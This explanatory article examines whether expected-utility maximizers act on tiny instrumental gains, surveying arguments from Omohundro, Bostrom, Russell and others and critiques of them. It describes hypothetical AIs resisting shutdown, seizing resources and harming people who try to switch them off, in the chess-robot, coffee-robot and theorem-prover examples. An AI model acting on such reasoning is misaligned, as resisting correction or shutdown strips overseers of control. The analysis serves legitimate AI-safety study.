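# Do expected-utility maximizers act on every small instrumental gain?

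## Expected utility and choosing the best option

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of how to choose between options whose results are uncertain. Each possible result of an option gets a score, which is multiplied by the probability of that result. The option with the highest sum of these products is the one to choose. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern foundation in 1944. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, and one that always follows this rule is an expected-utility maximizer.

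An expected-utility maximizer takes the best option, even if that option is better than the next by only one part in a billion. Writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence have built on this. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would share certain "basic drives", such as acquiring resources and protecting themselves, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea from 2012 on. Some writers go further and hold that a powerful enough AI would do these things even when it stood to gain almost nothing. Judging that claim requires some decision theory, most of it simple arithmetic.

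### Scoring an option

A decision problem has three parts. There are acts, which the agent can perform; states of the world, which it cannot control; and outcomes, which follow from an act and a state together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through a small case. Someone planning a long walk must decide whether to bring an umbrella, the chance of rain is 0.6, and the walker scores the outcomes like this:

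| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, unencumbered: 10 | 4 |

The scores are utilities, and the function that assigns a utility to every outcome is the agent's utility function. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it gives 5 whatever the weather, so the walker should take it. In general, for an act A,

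EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes o. Philosophers dispute how to read "given A" when an agent's choice is itself evidence about the state of the world, but the rival readings agree in cases like this one, where carrying an umbrella has no bearing on the weather.

Most decision theorists now treat utility as a measure of preference, not of pleasure or money. One outcome has more utility than another for an agent exactly when the agent prefers it. The preferences need not be selfish or even sensible. A parent who would die to save a child has a utility function, and so would a machine whose preferences depended only on the number of paperclips in existence.

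### The set of best options

The argmax is the set of available options with the highest expected utility. When the chance of rain is 60 percent, it contains only taking the umbrella. At exactly 50 percent, taking and leaving the umbrella both score 5, so both are in the argmax and a maximizer may do either. If the chance rises to 50.0000001 percent, leaving the umbrella scores 4.99999999 and is no longer in the argmax, so a maximizer must take it.

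If the nuisance of working out the odds matters to the walker, it belongs in the utilities. Once the walker has counted it and everything else that matters, the option with the higher expected utility is the better choice, even if the difference seems too small to bother with.

Most decisions come in sequences, so it helps to treat the agent as choosing a plan. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents a situation as a tree with points where the agent chooses, points where chance intervenes, and a final outcome at the end of every path. A plan specifies what to do at each choice point, possibly at random, and so determines the probability of every final outcome. The maximizer follows a plan whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any other. Tarsney's trees are finite, which guarantees that a best plan exists. Without some restriction like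 this, there may be no best option. For example, an agent that wants to name the largest number it can, and may name any number below 1, has no best choice.

### Four axioms and a theorem

So far the utilities have come from nowhere, and so has the idea of averaging them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern supplied both by starting from preferences. They considered an agent that ranks lotteries, where a lottery is any assignment of probabilities to outcomes, and laid down conditions on the ranking. In the now usual version there are four:

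- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good, to the agent, as B.
- **Independence:** if the agent likes A at least as much as B, it still does after someone mixes the same chance of a third thing, C, into both.

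The theorem is that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility under some fixed utility function. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

The proof also shows what a utility is. It assigns 1 to the agent's best outcome and 0 to its worst. For any outcome in between, there is a gamble between the best and worst that the agent finds exactly as good as having that outcome for certain. The outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveler choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok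 therefore has a utility of 3/4 for this traveler.

In a coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam, independence lets us replace Bangkok with its equivalent gamble without making the coin flip better or worse. The result is a lottery with a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam, and 3/8 is also the expected utility of the coin flip (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 0). The same procedure turns any lottery into an equally good gamble between the best and worst outcomes, in which the chance of the best outcome equals the original lottery's expected utility. Ranking lotteries by expected utility is therefore the same as ranking them by the chance of the best outcome in their equivalent gambles.

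In one step of the proof, Li shows that if an agent prefers p to q, it strictly prefers whichever mixture of the two puts more weight on p, however small the difference. An agent that was indifferent to very small improvements in its chances would therefore violate the axioms. Whether real agents obey the axioms is contested.

The theorem also applies only when the probabilities are given, as in a casino. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that if an agent's preferences satisfy a longer list of axioms, both its probabilities and its utilities can be recovered from those preferences.

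### How small is tiny?

An agent's preferences do not determine the unit or the zero point of its utility scale. The traveler's utilities could be 0, 3/4 and 1, or they could be 1, 4 and 5. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, does not change any of the agent's choices, just as converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change the weather. So a gain of "0.001 units of utility" is neither large nor small in itself. Multiplying the whole scale by a million makes it a gain of 1,000 without changing anything the agent does.

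Two sets of utilities that rank the outcomes in the same order can still lead to different choices. Suppose the walker's utilities for getting wet, being dry but encumbered, and being dry and unencumbered were 2, 4 and 8 instead of 0, 5 and 10. Leaving the umbrella would then have an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so leaving it would become the better choice. For two sets of utilities to describe the same agent, the size of each difference relative to the others must be the same in both.

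We can therefore measure a gain by dividing it by the difference in utility between the agent's worst and best outcomes. The umbrella leads by 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, which is a tenth. If we double all the utilities and add 3, it leads by 2 on a scale from 3 to 23, which is still a tenth. From here on, a "tiny" gain is one that is a tiny fraction of the difference between worst and best. On a scale from 0 to 1, this fraction is simply the difference in expected utility. By the construction above, a gain of one billionth on that scale is worth exactly as much to the agent as moving a one-in-a-billion chance from its worst outcome to its best.

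The distance must run from the worst to the best of all the outcomes the agent ranks, not only those at stake in the current choice. If the walker also assigns a utility of −990 to being struck by lightning, the scale is 1,000 units long and the umbrella's lead shrinks from a tenth of the scale to a thousandth, but the walker still takes the umbrella for the same reason. A gain can therefore be tiny relative to the scale just because the agent's best or worst outcome is extreme. For a machine that valued every paperclip equally and whose ranking included a galaxy full of them, a planet's worth would be a tiny gain.

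The measure can compare one agent's gains with each other, but it cannot weigh a machine's gain against a person's loss, because utilities drawn from different agents' preferences share no common unit. It also needs a worst and a best outcome. Tarsney ensures that both exist by assuming that the number of possible outcomes is finite, which allows every utility to lie between 0 and 1. If an agent's utility can grow without limit, no such scale exists, and a gain can be tiny only relative to some other chosen difference in utility. Unbounded value is a problem for expected utility theory more generally, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists it among four major challenges to the theory.

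### Goals, advantages and margins

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The agent's utility function over final outcomes represents this goal, and expected utility theory does not restrict what the goal can be. Other things matter to the agent only because they help it achieve the goal.

An instrumental advantage is a way that having something, such as money or continued operation, would help an agent reach its final goal, ignoring costs. The net margin of an instrumental step is the expected utility of the best plan that includes the step minus that of the best plan without it, counting all costs and risks.

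Suppose a program's only final goal is to prove a certain theorem. Success has utility 1 and failure 0, so its expected utility equals its chance of success. On its present computer, it has a 0.90 chance. If a second computer simply appeared, the chance would be 0.95, an instrumental advantage of 0.05. But the program would have to ask for the machine, which would take time and might make the owner lose patience and cancel the project. If the best plan that includes asking gives a 0.88 chance, the net margin is −0.02, and an expected-utility maximizer does not ask. It does ask if that plan gives 0.900000001, even though the net margin is only one billionth.

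In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow gives the example of becoming a billionaire. Being a billionaire might well help Gallow's ends, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the chance of failure. Gallow argues that talk of what an AI "will be incentivised" to do often slides from the idea that something would help the AI's ends to the idea that the AI is likely to pursue it. Only the net margin, the expected utility of the best plan with a step minus that of the best plan without it, predicts whether a maximizer takes the step. If the net margin is positive, every optimal plan includes the step, and if it is negative, none does.

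### Calculating and merely fitting

None of this requires the agent to calculate expected utilities. Tarsney calls an agent a maximizer if there is a utility function that its choices always maximize, whatever process produces them. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the values of language models, applies the term to agents that *attempt* to maximize their expected utility. This distinction is old. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) contrasts a "mentalistic" reading, on which utilities are psychologically real, with a "behaviouristic" one, on which they merely represent preferences. Philosophers tend to favour the mentalistic reading and economists the behaviouristic one.

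Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supports only the weaker, behaviouristic claim that an agent whose preferences satisfy its axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. Several philosophers have pointed out that the same agent can also be described as having different beliefs and following a different rule. Tarsney's definition is more useful here because the question is what a maximizer would do. An agent whose choices exactly match expected-utility maximization in every possible case acts on tiny gains, whether or not it calculates expected utilities.

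Observed choices fit a utility function only roughly, and we only ever see a limited number of them. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve language models choose between investment portfolios by answering with a single letter. A simple utility function, expected return minus a penalty for risk, described the choices reasonably well, and the models' rankings were close to transitive. But adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the original two shifted the odds between those two. This instability showed up in the choices only when a model was already nearly indifferent, as it would be between options that differ by a tiny gain.

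Their account of how the models choose shows how an agent can have something like a utility function and still be nearly blind to tiny gains. A language model gives each possible answer an internal score and then picks at random, with odds that depend on the scores:

P(A) / P(B) = exp((u_A − u_B) / τ).

Here u_A and u_B are the scores of the two answers, and the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, the model is about 2.7 times as likely to pick A as B if A scores one point higher, but almost equally likely to pick either if A scores only a billionth of a point higher. The model always picks the higher-scoring answer, however small the lead, only in the limit as the temperature approaches zero.

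Models that reason in writing before they answer come closer to calculating expected payoffs. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered a small model, Qwen3-4B, a choice between a sure sum and a gamble. With reasoning enabled, the model switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble at about the point where the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure sum. It was maximizing expected money, though the test used only a coarse grid of amounts. A prompt that put the model in a mildly fearful role easily disrupted this pattern, and the model then never gambled.

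## The argument, premise by premise

The claim that an AI would act on a very small advantage grew out of a broader claim that machines with quite different goals would end up behaving alike. Most writers who made the broader claim said little about how large an advantage had to be for an AI to act on it.

### A robot that plays chess

Steve Omohundro set out the broader claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have several "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be "present unless explicitly counteracted".

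Omohundro gave a ten-minute version of the argument in Memphis that March. The previous speaker, who discussed military robots, had joked that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro replies that even a chess robot could do harm. He argues that the robot will act to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it could then play no more chess, a very bad result by its own standard. It will also try to gather resources (space, time, matter and usable energy), because more of these help with almost any goal. To Omohundro, it did not matter whether the machine ran on neural networks or theorem provers, as long as it took the actions most likely to achieve its goal.

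In the talk, Omohundro limited his argument to "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system" and said the robot would misbehave unless someone designed it "very carefully". But he made unqualified predictions about the machines the argument covers, saying that the robot "will resist being turned off".

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives a later version of the argument, based on expected utility. A future without chess has very low utility for the chess robot, so maximizing expected utility gives it the subgoal of staying plugged in. Nothing in its utility function counts against murder, so it may kill a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it. It may also rob banks to pay for chess tutors.

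Two passages in that essay come close to the claim about tiny gains. In one, Omohundro expects such systems to make "every joule of energy, every atom, every bit of storage" count. The other concerns how a system divides resources among its own parts. Suppose the robot splits its computing time between studying openings and studying endgames. If one more second on endgames would add slightly more expected utility than one more on openings, the robot gains by moving a second to endgames. It keeps moving seconds until an extra one is worth the same in both places. When moving time is free, the robot corrects even the smallest difference. But Omohundro was writing there about efficiency, and did not extend the point to off switches.

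By 2016 the argument had shrunk to a few conditionals. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro reasons that if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources help you play better, "then you should try to get more resources". The exceptions are "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning yourself off, which Omohundro sets aside as irrelevant to most real systems. The sentence does not mention what you would have to give up to get the resources. Omohundro infers that you should try to get them from the fact that they would help, and Gallow objects to this inference. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also objects, because an agent may have other goals that favor doing the opposite.

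Counteracting a drive is difficult. In an essay on the website of Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, the builders of the chess robot want to stop it robbing people at cash machines. They make it averse to standing within ten feet of one, and it robs people from just outside that distance. They teach it that stealing money is wrong, and it steals something else. Each repair makes one plan unattractive, so the robot switches to the next-best plan. The net gain shrinks each time, but an expected-utility maximizer still acts on it as long as it is positive.

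### Bostrom's version

The name "instrumental convergence" comes from Bostrom (2012), *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Bostrom lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology, and resources.

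This is more guarded than Omohundro's "will resist", although the paper's abstract is bolder. Bostrom goes on to qualify almost every entry on the list. A program that can copy itself may not care whether a particular copy survives. An agent with reliable advisers may have little use for more intelligence. Bostrom's footnote here describes the sea squirt, whose larva attaches itself permanently to a rock and then digests part of its brain. The benefits of a new technology have to outweigh the effort and resources needed to get it and learn to use it. Agents that cannot gather resources easily may often find that doing so is not worthwhile.

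Most of these qualifications do not apply to a superintelligent agent that has no serious rivals. Such an agent could expand through space by launching one self-reproducing probe, so it would need to spend its own resources only once. Bostrom concludes that expanding could be worthwhile even for an agent that had little use for the extra resources. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use the resources of other star systems to compute better plans for that planet and build stronger defenses around it.

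Two footnotes go further. One considers an agent that discounts the future so heavily that resources gained 100 million years from now are worth almost nothing to it today. Bostrom argues that the agent would still plan to launch another probe at that date, because the same discount shrinks the cost of launching it. If the benefit is 3 and the cost is 2, dividing both by a trillion leaves the benefit larger. The other footnote imagines an expected-utility maximizer that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to recheck its work, with each check adding less than the one before. It would go on "so long as there were no alternative action with a higher expected utility". This is very nearly the claim about tiny gains, but it applies only if the checking has no relevant cost to the agent.

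### Coffee and ergs

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave the argument its best-known slogan, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* credits him with it in 2016. His clearest statement about small margins came in a 2019 online argument with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's leading AI researcher, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. LeCun and Zador had just published an article arguing that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate.

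In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell describes a toy Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves from state to state and collects rewards. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has "some probability, however small" of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell claims that the best policy always includes pressing the button.

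Let the coffee be worth 1, let p be the chance that the human switches the robot off first, and suppose the robot otherwise always succeeds. Leaving the human alone has an expected utility of 1 − p, and pressing the button has an expected utility of 1, so pressing is better by p. If p is one in a billion, the robot presses the button for an expected gain of one billionth.

Zador objected that attacking humans "comes at considerable risk", since they might retaliate. Russell correctly answered that this changes the example, in which pressing the button has no downside. But the conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. If pressing carries a chance r that the robot will fail to deliver the coffee, the margin becomes p − r, and a robot facing a one-in-a-billion threat should not press a button that has a one-in-a-million chance of causing that failure. In a magazine interview that LeCun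 quotes in the same thread, Russell said that "any risk to the coffee has to be countered". For a maximizer, this holds only when countering the risk reduces expected utility by less than the risk itself does.

*Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, a later commentary, argues that both sides missed the question they should have debated. That question is how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, given a fixed model of the world and some beliefs about what goal the agent might have.

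Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses small gains in a thread that the institute republished as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. The thread answers people who expect a superintelligence to leave Earth alone because the solar system contains so much else. Near the end, Yudkowsky imagines that training gives an AI a messy utility function with a hundred pieces. He writes that at least one piece probably covers enough of the world that the AI "can always do a little better by expending one more erg of energy" (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule).

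The argument needs only one part of the AI's utility to keep rising with extra energy. Suppose the utility is the sum of a hundred parts, and more energy can't raise ninety-nine of them. If the last part still rises with each extra erg, however slowly, then so does the sum, provided that collecting the erg does not lower the other ninety-nine. Yudkowsky offers this point "with some hesitation", as one of several technical remarks behind a simpler argument.

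Some warnings about AI seeking power don't depend on the claim that an AI would act on every tiny gain. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) object that most earlier writers argued in abstract terms, and they restate the worry for neural networks trained with human feedback. Such systems could learn goals that conflict with ours, and would then likely pursue them by acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. This argument requires only that a system consistently selects behavior by predicting whether it will lead to outcomes the system favors, and such a system can still ignore an advantage of one in a million.

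### Three premises

The claim about tiny gains needs stronger assumptions. Put together, they look like this:

1. The agent always chooses an option with the highest expected utility.
2. For almost any final goal, some available plan that adds resources or lowers the chance of shutdown has a positive net margin.
3. The agent is powerful enough to find, assess and carry out that plan.

The conclusion is that, for almost any final goal, the agent adds to its resources or lowers its chance of shutdown, however small the net gain. The argument is valid because a maximizer takes any step with a positive net gain, provided it can find the plan and carry it out.

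The conclusion covers gains "however small" only because premise 1 sets no minimum gain. Tarsney also assumes expected-utility maximization, and calls it "undeniably a substantive assumption". Omohundro argued separately that self-improving machines would come to maximize expected utility. If we weaken the premise so that the agent only tends to take plans that help it a lot, the argument still covers Omohundro's chess robot, which stands to lose all its future games, but it no longer applies to a one-in-a-million advantage.

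Premise 2 is that some plan for getting the resources beats every plan that does without them, by a margin of any size. The older texts are least precise here. In his one-sentence version, Omohundro claims only that resources would help, which is weaker than the premise. Bostrom goes from "would increase the chances" to "likely to be pursued" without stating the comparison between plans.

It also allows the plan to differ from one goal to the next. A program that wants to prove theorems might do best with more processors, and one that wants to protect a forest might do best with more land. So even if nearly every agent gains by acquiring something, there may be no single thing that nearly all of them gain by acquiring. Similarly, Tarsney proves that no convergent instrumental goal ranks all the options an agent might face, so in many situations we cannot say which option such a goal favors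 without knowing the agent's final goals.

A plan can also have a positive margin without being drastic. The best way to lower the chance of shutdown may be to do good work, or to keep a spare battery. Bostrom similarly warns that we can predict that an agent will pursue convergent values better than we can predict which actions it will take to pursue them. The murders in Omohundro's examples follow only if violence also works better than the alternatives.

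An ordinary chess engine is not powerful in the sense of premise 3, which requires an agent to be able to act outside the game and to see that doing so would help. The engine picks the best move it can find among the legal moves. Buying a second computer is not one of them, so the engine never considers it, however much it would help. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, takes Omohundro to be describing AIs of the kind that already existed. Chess engines would refute that claim. Omohundro invited this reading by telling the Memphis audience that his argument covered every system discussed at the conference, but in the same sentence he limited the claim to systems that are "sufficiently powerful".

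### One part in a million

Suppose the operators of the theorem-proving program, whose expected utility is its chance of finding a proof, ask to suspend it for an afternoon. Its chance of eventually finding the proof is 0.900000 if it complies and 0.900001 if it resists. The difference is small because the operators will almost certainly start it up again. Each figure is for the best plan of its kind, so the net margin of resisting is 0.000001.

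| | Comply | Resist | Net margin of resisting | The maximizer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny advantage | 0.900000 | 0.900001 | +0.000001 | resist |
| Large advantage | 0.900000 | 0.990000 | +0.090000 | resist |
| Tiny advantage, with a further cost of 0.000002 | 0.900000 | 0.899999 | −0.000001 | comply |

The advantage in the second row is 90,000 times as large as in the first, but the maximizer resists just as readily and as often in both. An observer who saw only its choice could not tell which case it was in.

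The third row lowers the figure for resisting by two in a million, perhaps because there is that much extra chance that the operators notice the resistance and delete the program for good. The program now complies. In the second row, the same reduction would have taken the figure from 0.990000 to 0.989998 without changing the choice. A tiny margin therefore settles the choice as firmly as a large one, but a much smaller change can reverse it.

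The probabilities in the table are the program's own estimates. If it wrongly believed that resisting gave 0.899999, it would comply, even if a better-informed expert put the figure at 0.900001. We can predict its behavior from the real chances only if its estimates are accurate enough to rank the two plans correctly, and here the plans' chances differ only in the sixth decimal place. Such accuracy is part of *assessing* the plan, which premise 3 requires.

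### Why there is no urge to resist

The word "drive" makes the argument easy to misunderstand because it suggests a craving, and people can feel a weak craving without acting on it. A reader may then think of a one-in-a-million advantage as a faint craving that a sensible machine would ignore.

Bostrom addresses this in a footnote. Omohundro's term is "short and evocative", he writes, but it wrongly suggests that an AI feels instrumental goals the way people feel psychological drives, as urges that willpower can sometimes resist. Most people in modern societies have reason to file a tax return, since failing to do so brings trouble that would get in the way of almost everything else they want, but nobody would say that they have a drive to fill in tax forms. The article *Instrumental convergence* makes the same point about air travel. Everyone on a plane has a ticket, but it would be silly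 to infer that passengers have an independent urge to buy tickets.

The theorem-proving program likewise has no goal of surviving, however faint, that competes with its goal of proving the theorem. It has two plans and takes the one with the higher chance of success. Staying on matters only because it changes one of those chances, so ignoring the advantage would mean knowingly choosing the plan less likely to produce a proof. Omohundro makes a similar point in the Self-Aware Systems essay, where he calls the drives "economic", meaning that a system does not have to obey them but pays a price if it doesn't. In our example, giving up the advantage lowers the chance of a proof by one in a million. A person might happily accept that to avoid a quarrel, but if the program cared about quarrels, the figures in the table would already reflect it.

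LeCun's main reply to Russell was that instrumental subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", because otherwise non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate one another. That may well be true of orangutans, and it may be true of many machines. But for an expected-utility maximizer, a subgoal has no strength of its own. LeCun's observation therefore counts against premise 1, because it gives a reason to doubt that real agents are maximizers, but it doesn't affect whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

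The program's lack of an urge also helps its operators. An urge can outlast its purpose, as when someone keeps hoarding food long after a famine, but the program stops resisting as soon as the margin falls below zero. LeCun noted that once Russell's robot has delivered the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears and you can turn it off. He meant this as an objection, but for the robot in Russell's model it follows from the argument.

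## When an instrumental advantage is a net gain

The second premise is that for almost any final goal, some plan that adds resources or lowers the chance of shutdown is a net gain. Writers usually support this premise by pointing out that resources and survival are useful. But pursuing something useful can set the goal back more than it helps, or take effort that would help more elsewhere.

### Worth having and worth pursuing

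Gallow finds two claims in Bostrom's thesis. The first is that an agent would probably benefit from having power, technology and resources, and the second is that it would probably be rational for the agent to pursue them. The first is easier to establish, and Gallow's billionaire example shows that it can be true when the second is false.

If "power" is defined as the ability to pursue your ends at no cost, then it is trivially true that any agent is better off with more of it. Gallow points out that the same is true of cost-free birthday candles, but we should not conclude from this that superintelligent machines will carry them.

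Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the same two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad thinks Goal Pursuit is harder to show because agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank tomorrow even if sure of getting away with it. Agents also differ in how far they go, since most people want to be paid, few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The argument that AI will disempower humanity therefore needs a still stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, on which agents pursue power to a degree that would permanently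 disempower us if they succeeded.

A maximizer that declines to rob the bank isn't passing up a net gain. Its utilities include everything it cares about, so if it cares about fairness, the robbery has lower expected utility for that reason. If the robbery still had higher expected utility than the alternatives, even by one part in a billion, the maximizer would rob the bank.

With this reply, the conclusion follows from the premises, but the usefulness of money does not settle whether robbing the bank has a positive margin. That also depends on what else the agent cares about, and the instrumental convergence thesis was supposed to work without that knowledge. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne express sympathy for a related point about nation-states. A state that seeks power need not obliterate its competitors, since it may put at least a modest value on the welfare of people in other countries.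 If an agent would gain only a thousandth of its utility scale by harming people, very little concern for them is enough to outweigh the gain.

Delay, like scruples, can make an instrumental advantage a net loss. Gallow describes an agent whose sole goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no use for better technology or more resources, because getting them would only delay the delivery.

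Some people have suggested to Gallow that such costs will be much lower for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming the costs are low means assuming something about the agent's desires. This is true of a dislike of robbing banks, which does not fade as the robber gets better at it. Gallow's answer is less convincing for the risk of getting caught, which skilled robbers can reduce whatever they want the money for.

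### Compared with what?

Suppose the theorem-proving program has one spare day and three ways to spend it, of which it can choose only one:

| Plan | Chance of a proof |
|---|---|
| Carry on searching | 0.900 |
| Arrange for a second computer | 0.901 |
| Rewrite its search code | 0.902 |

Getting the second computer would be 0.001 better than carrying on, but the program rewrites its code instead. The net margin of getting the computer is 0.901 − 0.902 = −0.001, because the best plan without the computer is the rewrite. When steps exclude one another, at most one can have a positive net margin. A maximizer therefore acts on a small improvement over what it is already doing only if that step is also better than the best alternative. If the program had time for both steps, and doing both gave 0.903, it would do both.

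The philosopher Sharadin makes a similar point in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* by asking what it means for an action to promote a goal. Bostrom writes of things that "increase the chances" of success, but an increase has to be measured from some baseline. One possible baseline is the chance of success if the agent does nothing. Sharadin imagines a job applicant who will be hired only if they keep quiet. Doing nothing gets the applicant the job, but it can't raise the chances above those of doing nothing. Another possible baseline is the chance of success if the agent doesn't take that particular action. Suppose a letter to either the head of department or the dean would guarantee the job, and the applicant will write to one if not the other. Writing to the head of department then guarantees success without raising the chances.

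Sharadin's solution is to say only that an action promotes a goal compared with a particular alternative action. Almost whatever someone wants, they have a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison, but this should worry us only if those are likely to be their options. Likewise, acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes nearly any goal, but this is dangerous only when an agent has no third option. Sharadin notes that a basic income for artificial agents would provide one.

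It would be more worrying if agents had reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones. Sharadin argues that many goals give no such reason. If you want to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now, a dollar is as good as a million. An agent that wants ever more digits of pi could use the million, but Sharadin distinguishes having extreme resources from pursuing them. Pursuing them is harder, and some of the ways it can fail are more devastating than any way of failing to get a moderate amount.

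The usefulness of resources alone is therefore not enough to support premise 2. The premise may still be true, since an agent that wants digits of pi and can get vast resources safely will get them. Sharadin also sets aside how strong such reasons are, but suspects that they are extremely weak. A maximizer acts on even a very weak reason unless something outweighs it, but a very weak reason is easily outweighed.

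### Positions that are better for almost any goal

Tarsney answers Gallow by looking for positions that are worth more to an agent whatever its final goal. Each position is a point in a decision tree, and Tarsney describes it by the set of lotteries the agent could bring about from there. An agent has more power when this set is larger.

To represent our ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney assigns its utilities at random. The random process must treat all outcomes alike and must not rule out any pattern of utilities. It must also, with probability 1, produce an agent that prefers some outcomes to others. A "random agent" is an expected-utility maximizer whose utilities come from such a process and which picks at random when options tie. Tarsney then defines three strengths of convergence for a ranking of positions. Each concerns a random agent choosing between two positions that the ranking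 places in order:

- **Weak:** the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one.
- **Strict:** the agent is more likely to choose the higher position.
- **Absolute:** the agent chooses the higher position with probability 1.

The simplest ranking places one position above another if the first offers every lottery the second does, plus at least one more. Suppose the only possible outcomes are a red, a blue and a green prize. An agent can choose red or blue from the lower position and any of the three from the higher one. If no two prizes tie, a random agent has a one-third chance of liking green best, in which case it strictly prefers the higher position. Otherwise its favorite is available from both, so it picks a position by tossing a coin. It therefore chooses the higher position two-thirds of the time (1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3).

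Tarsney's proof of strict convergence generalizes this. The larger set is never worse, because the agent can still do whatever it would have done with the smaller one. Some utility functions rank the additional lottery above everything in the smaller set. Slight changes to those functions preserve this ranking, so a random agent has some chance of having such a function. All other agents are indifferent between the two positions, so the larger set's net margin is exactly zero for them, and they won't give up anything to get it.

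For an advantage to benefit an agent whatever it prefers, the set of lotteries the agent can choose from has to grow in every direction. Suppose an agent names one of three prizes and gets it with probability 0.8, with a 0.1 chance of each of the others. A better position raises the 0.8 to 0.9 and cuts the other chances to 0.05. If the agent's utilities are 1 for its favorite prize, x for the second and 0 for the last, its expected utility rises from 0.8 + 0.1x to 0.9 + 0.05x, a gain of 0.1 − 0.05x. Since x can't exceed 1, every such agent gains at least 0.05, whichever prize it prefers.

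The general proof starts from the best lottery in the smaller set. The larger set extends beyond that lottery in every direction, so it contains another that shifts a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Any agent that isn't indifferent among all outcomes prefers the new lottery, though the gain may be tiny. This is the closest the literature comes to a proof of premise 2. Tarsney suggests that general-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power could expand an agent's options in this way, but admits that this "involves quite a bit of idealization".

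The proof compares positions the agent has already reached, so it leaves out what the agent loses in reaching them. Tarsney also says that a real agent will "rarely if ever" face options ranked in either of these ways, because most choices close off some possibilities while opening others. A program that takes over a data center may gain computing power but lose its operators' cooperation.

Tarsney finds a less demanding ranking that is still strictly convergent, which allows the outcomes in one set to be swapped for those in another before comparing sizes. But the proof shows that no ranking can cover every case. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that finds three outcomes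 perfect and one terrible should choose the first position and rule out the terrible one, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and three terrible should choose the second position and raise the chance of the perfect one, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. So which position offers more useful power depends on how many of the outcomes the agent finds perfect.

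The exception is an agent with a real chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. For such an agent the trade-offs largely disappear, and Tarsney expects most maximizers to find that chance tempting unless their prospects are already very good or the drawbacks of pursuing it are very large. In a world where many parties share power and seeking it is risky, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what agents will do.

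### How much risk a small gain can buy

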